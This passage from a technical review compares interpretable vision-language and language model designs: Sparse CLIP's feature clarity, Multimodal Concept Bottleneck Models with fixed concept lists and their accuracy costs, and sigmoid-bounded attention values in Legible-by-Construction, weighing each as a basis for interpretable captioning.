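Qin and colleagues also compared how consistent the features are, using a separate CLIP model to calculate the average similarity between pairs of all the images that activate a feature. On ImageNet this measure, called clarity, was 0.55 to 0.56 for Sparse CLIP and 0.52 for two existing autoencoders, with a dataset baseline of 0.485. High clarity means that CLIP represents a feature's images similarly, but a person may still be unable to name what they have in common. In an earlier study that Qin and colleagues cite, most autoencoder features responded only to images or only to text,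 which can make them harder to name.

Autoencoders would have a practical advantage for captioning, because researchers could insert one into a trained captioner and compare its captions with and without the reconstruction. The baseline would then have the same weights. The autoencoder would have to reconstruct every vector that the language model receives, since any vector left unchanged could carry information that the display doesn't show.

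### Names chosen in advance

Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, decide what the features mean before training. They leave CLIP's two encoders unchanged and follow each with a layer that scores a fixed list of concepts. An object detector determines which concepts the image layer should find, and a language model measures how closely each concept relates to a text. A second loss rewards correct matches between images and texts.

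The model compares an image and a text using only these scores. It sets negative scores to zero, multiplies the two scores for each concept, and divides each product by the lengths of the two vectors. Suppose an image has scores of 0.9 for "dog" and 0.4 for "frisbee", and a caption has 0.8 and 0.6. The vector lengths are 0.985 and 1, so "dog" contributes 0.73 to the similarity and "frisbee" contributes 0.24. A user can see why the caption matched and can set either score to zero.

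This readability lowers accuracy when one general list has to work for every task. With 15,000 concepts and no training on the test datasets, the model's average accuracy on seven classification tasks was 9.8 points below CLIP's. On birds, accuracy fell from 62.3% to 36.3%, perhaps because the list lacked the details that distinguish species. On MS COCO, the model found the right image for a caption in 32.9% of cases, compared with 36.6% for CLIP, and the right caption for an image in 41.9%, compared with 56.3%.

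Finding a caption for an image is the closest of these tasks to writing one. The loss of 14.4 points is about five times Sparse CLIP's loss on the same type of test. Part of the difference may come from training, because Qin and colleagues trained their whole model on billions of pairs, while Shi and colleagues trained only the two added layers on a far smaller collection. But the difference also fits the results of Koh and colleagues, whose bird classifier lost little accuracy with a narrow layer and much more when each unit had to match a named concept.

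The object detector is a further limitation because, as Shi and colleagues note, it makes the image layer more sensitive to concrete objects than to abstract meanings. The study doesn't test captioning, but a captioner built on these scores would probably have the same difficulty with relations as the concept lists in earlier captioners.

To check whether the concepts control the answer, the researchers increased the scores of concepts that their labels marked as present. In a version adapted to ImageNet, this raised accuracy from 81.7% to 87.1%. When they shuffled the labels among the concepts, accuracy was 81.1%, so the gain depends on which concepts are increased. But the labels may reveal the correct class. For training images, the detector searched only for concepts associated with that class. If the researchers labelled the test images the same way, increasing those concepts would favour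 the correct class even if the detector had learned little about the photograph.

### Attention values between 0 and 1

All these designs apply to models that process images. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, instead changes the value vectors that attention carries between tokens in a text-only model. The numbers in an ordinary value vector have no fixed scale. Oskin passes each one through a sigmoid function, which keeps it between 0 and 1, so it can represent how strongly a feature is present.

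For example, suppose the weights in an image are 0.67 for a dog patch and 0.24 for a grass patch, and their values for an "animal" feature are 0.9 and 0.1. The dog patch then contributes 0.60 and the grass patch 0.02. A reader would know both how much weight the model gave each patch and how strong the feature was there.

Bounding a value doesn't necessarily make it easy to interpret, so Oskin adds two penalties. One is proportional to the value v and pushes it towards 0. The other is proportional to v(1 − v), which is largest at 0.5, and pushes the value towards 0 or 1. With both penalties and all heads bounded, 59% of the values switched clearly between on and off depending on the text. About half of the examples that Oskin examined had a recognisable meaning, such as people or business.

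The model has 125 million parameters, and each result comes from a single training run. With half of the heads bounded, it performed about as well as an ordinary model. With all heads bounded, its score on BLiMP, a grammar test, barely changed (from 80.7% to 80.3%), but it correctly predicted the last word of a passage 23.1% of the time, down from 25.4%. Its perplexity on those words, which is higher when the model gives the correct word a lower probability, rose from 109 to 146. Someone would still have to name the features of a captioner with bounded values.
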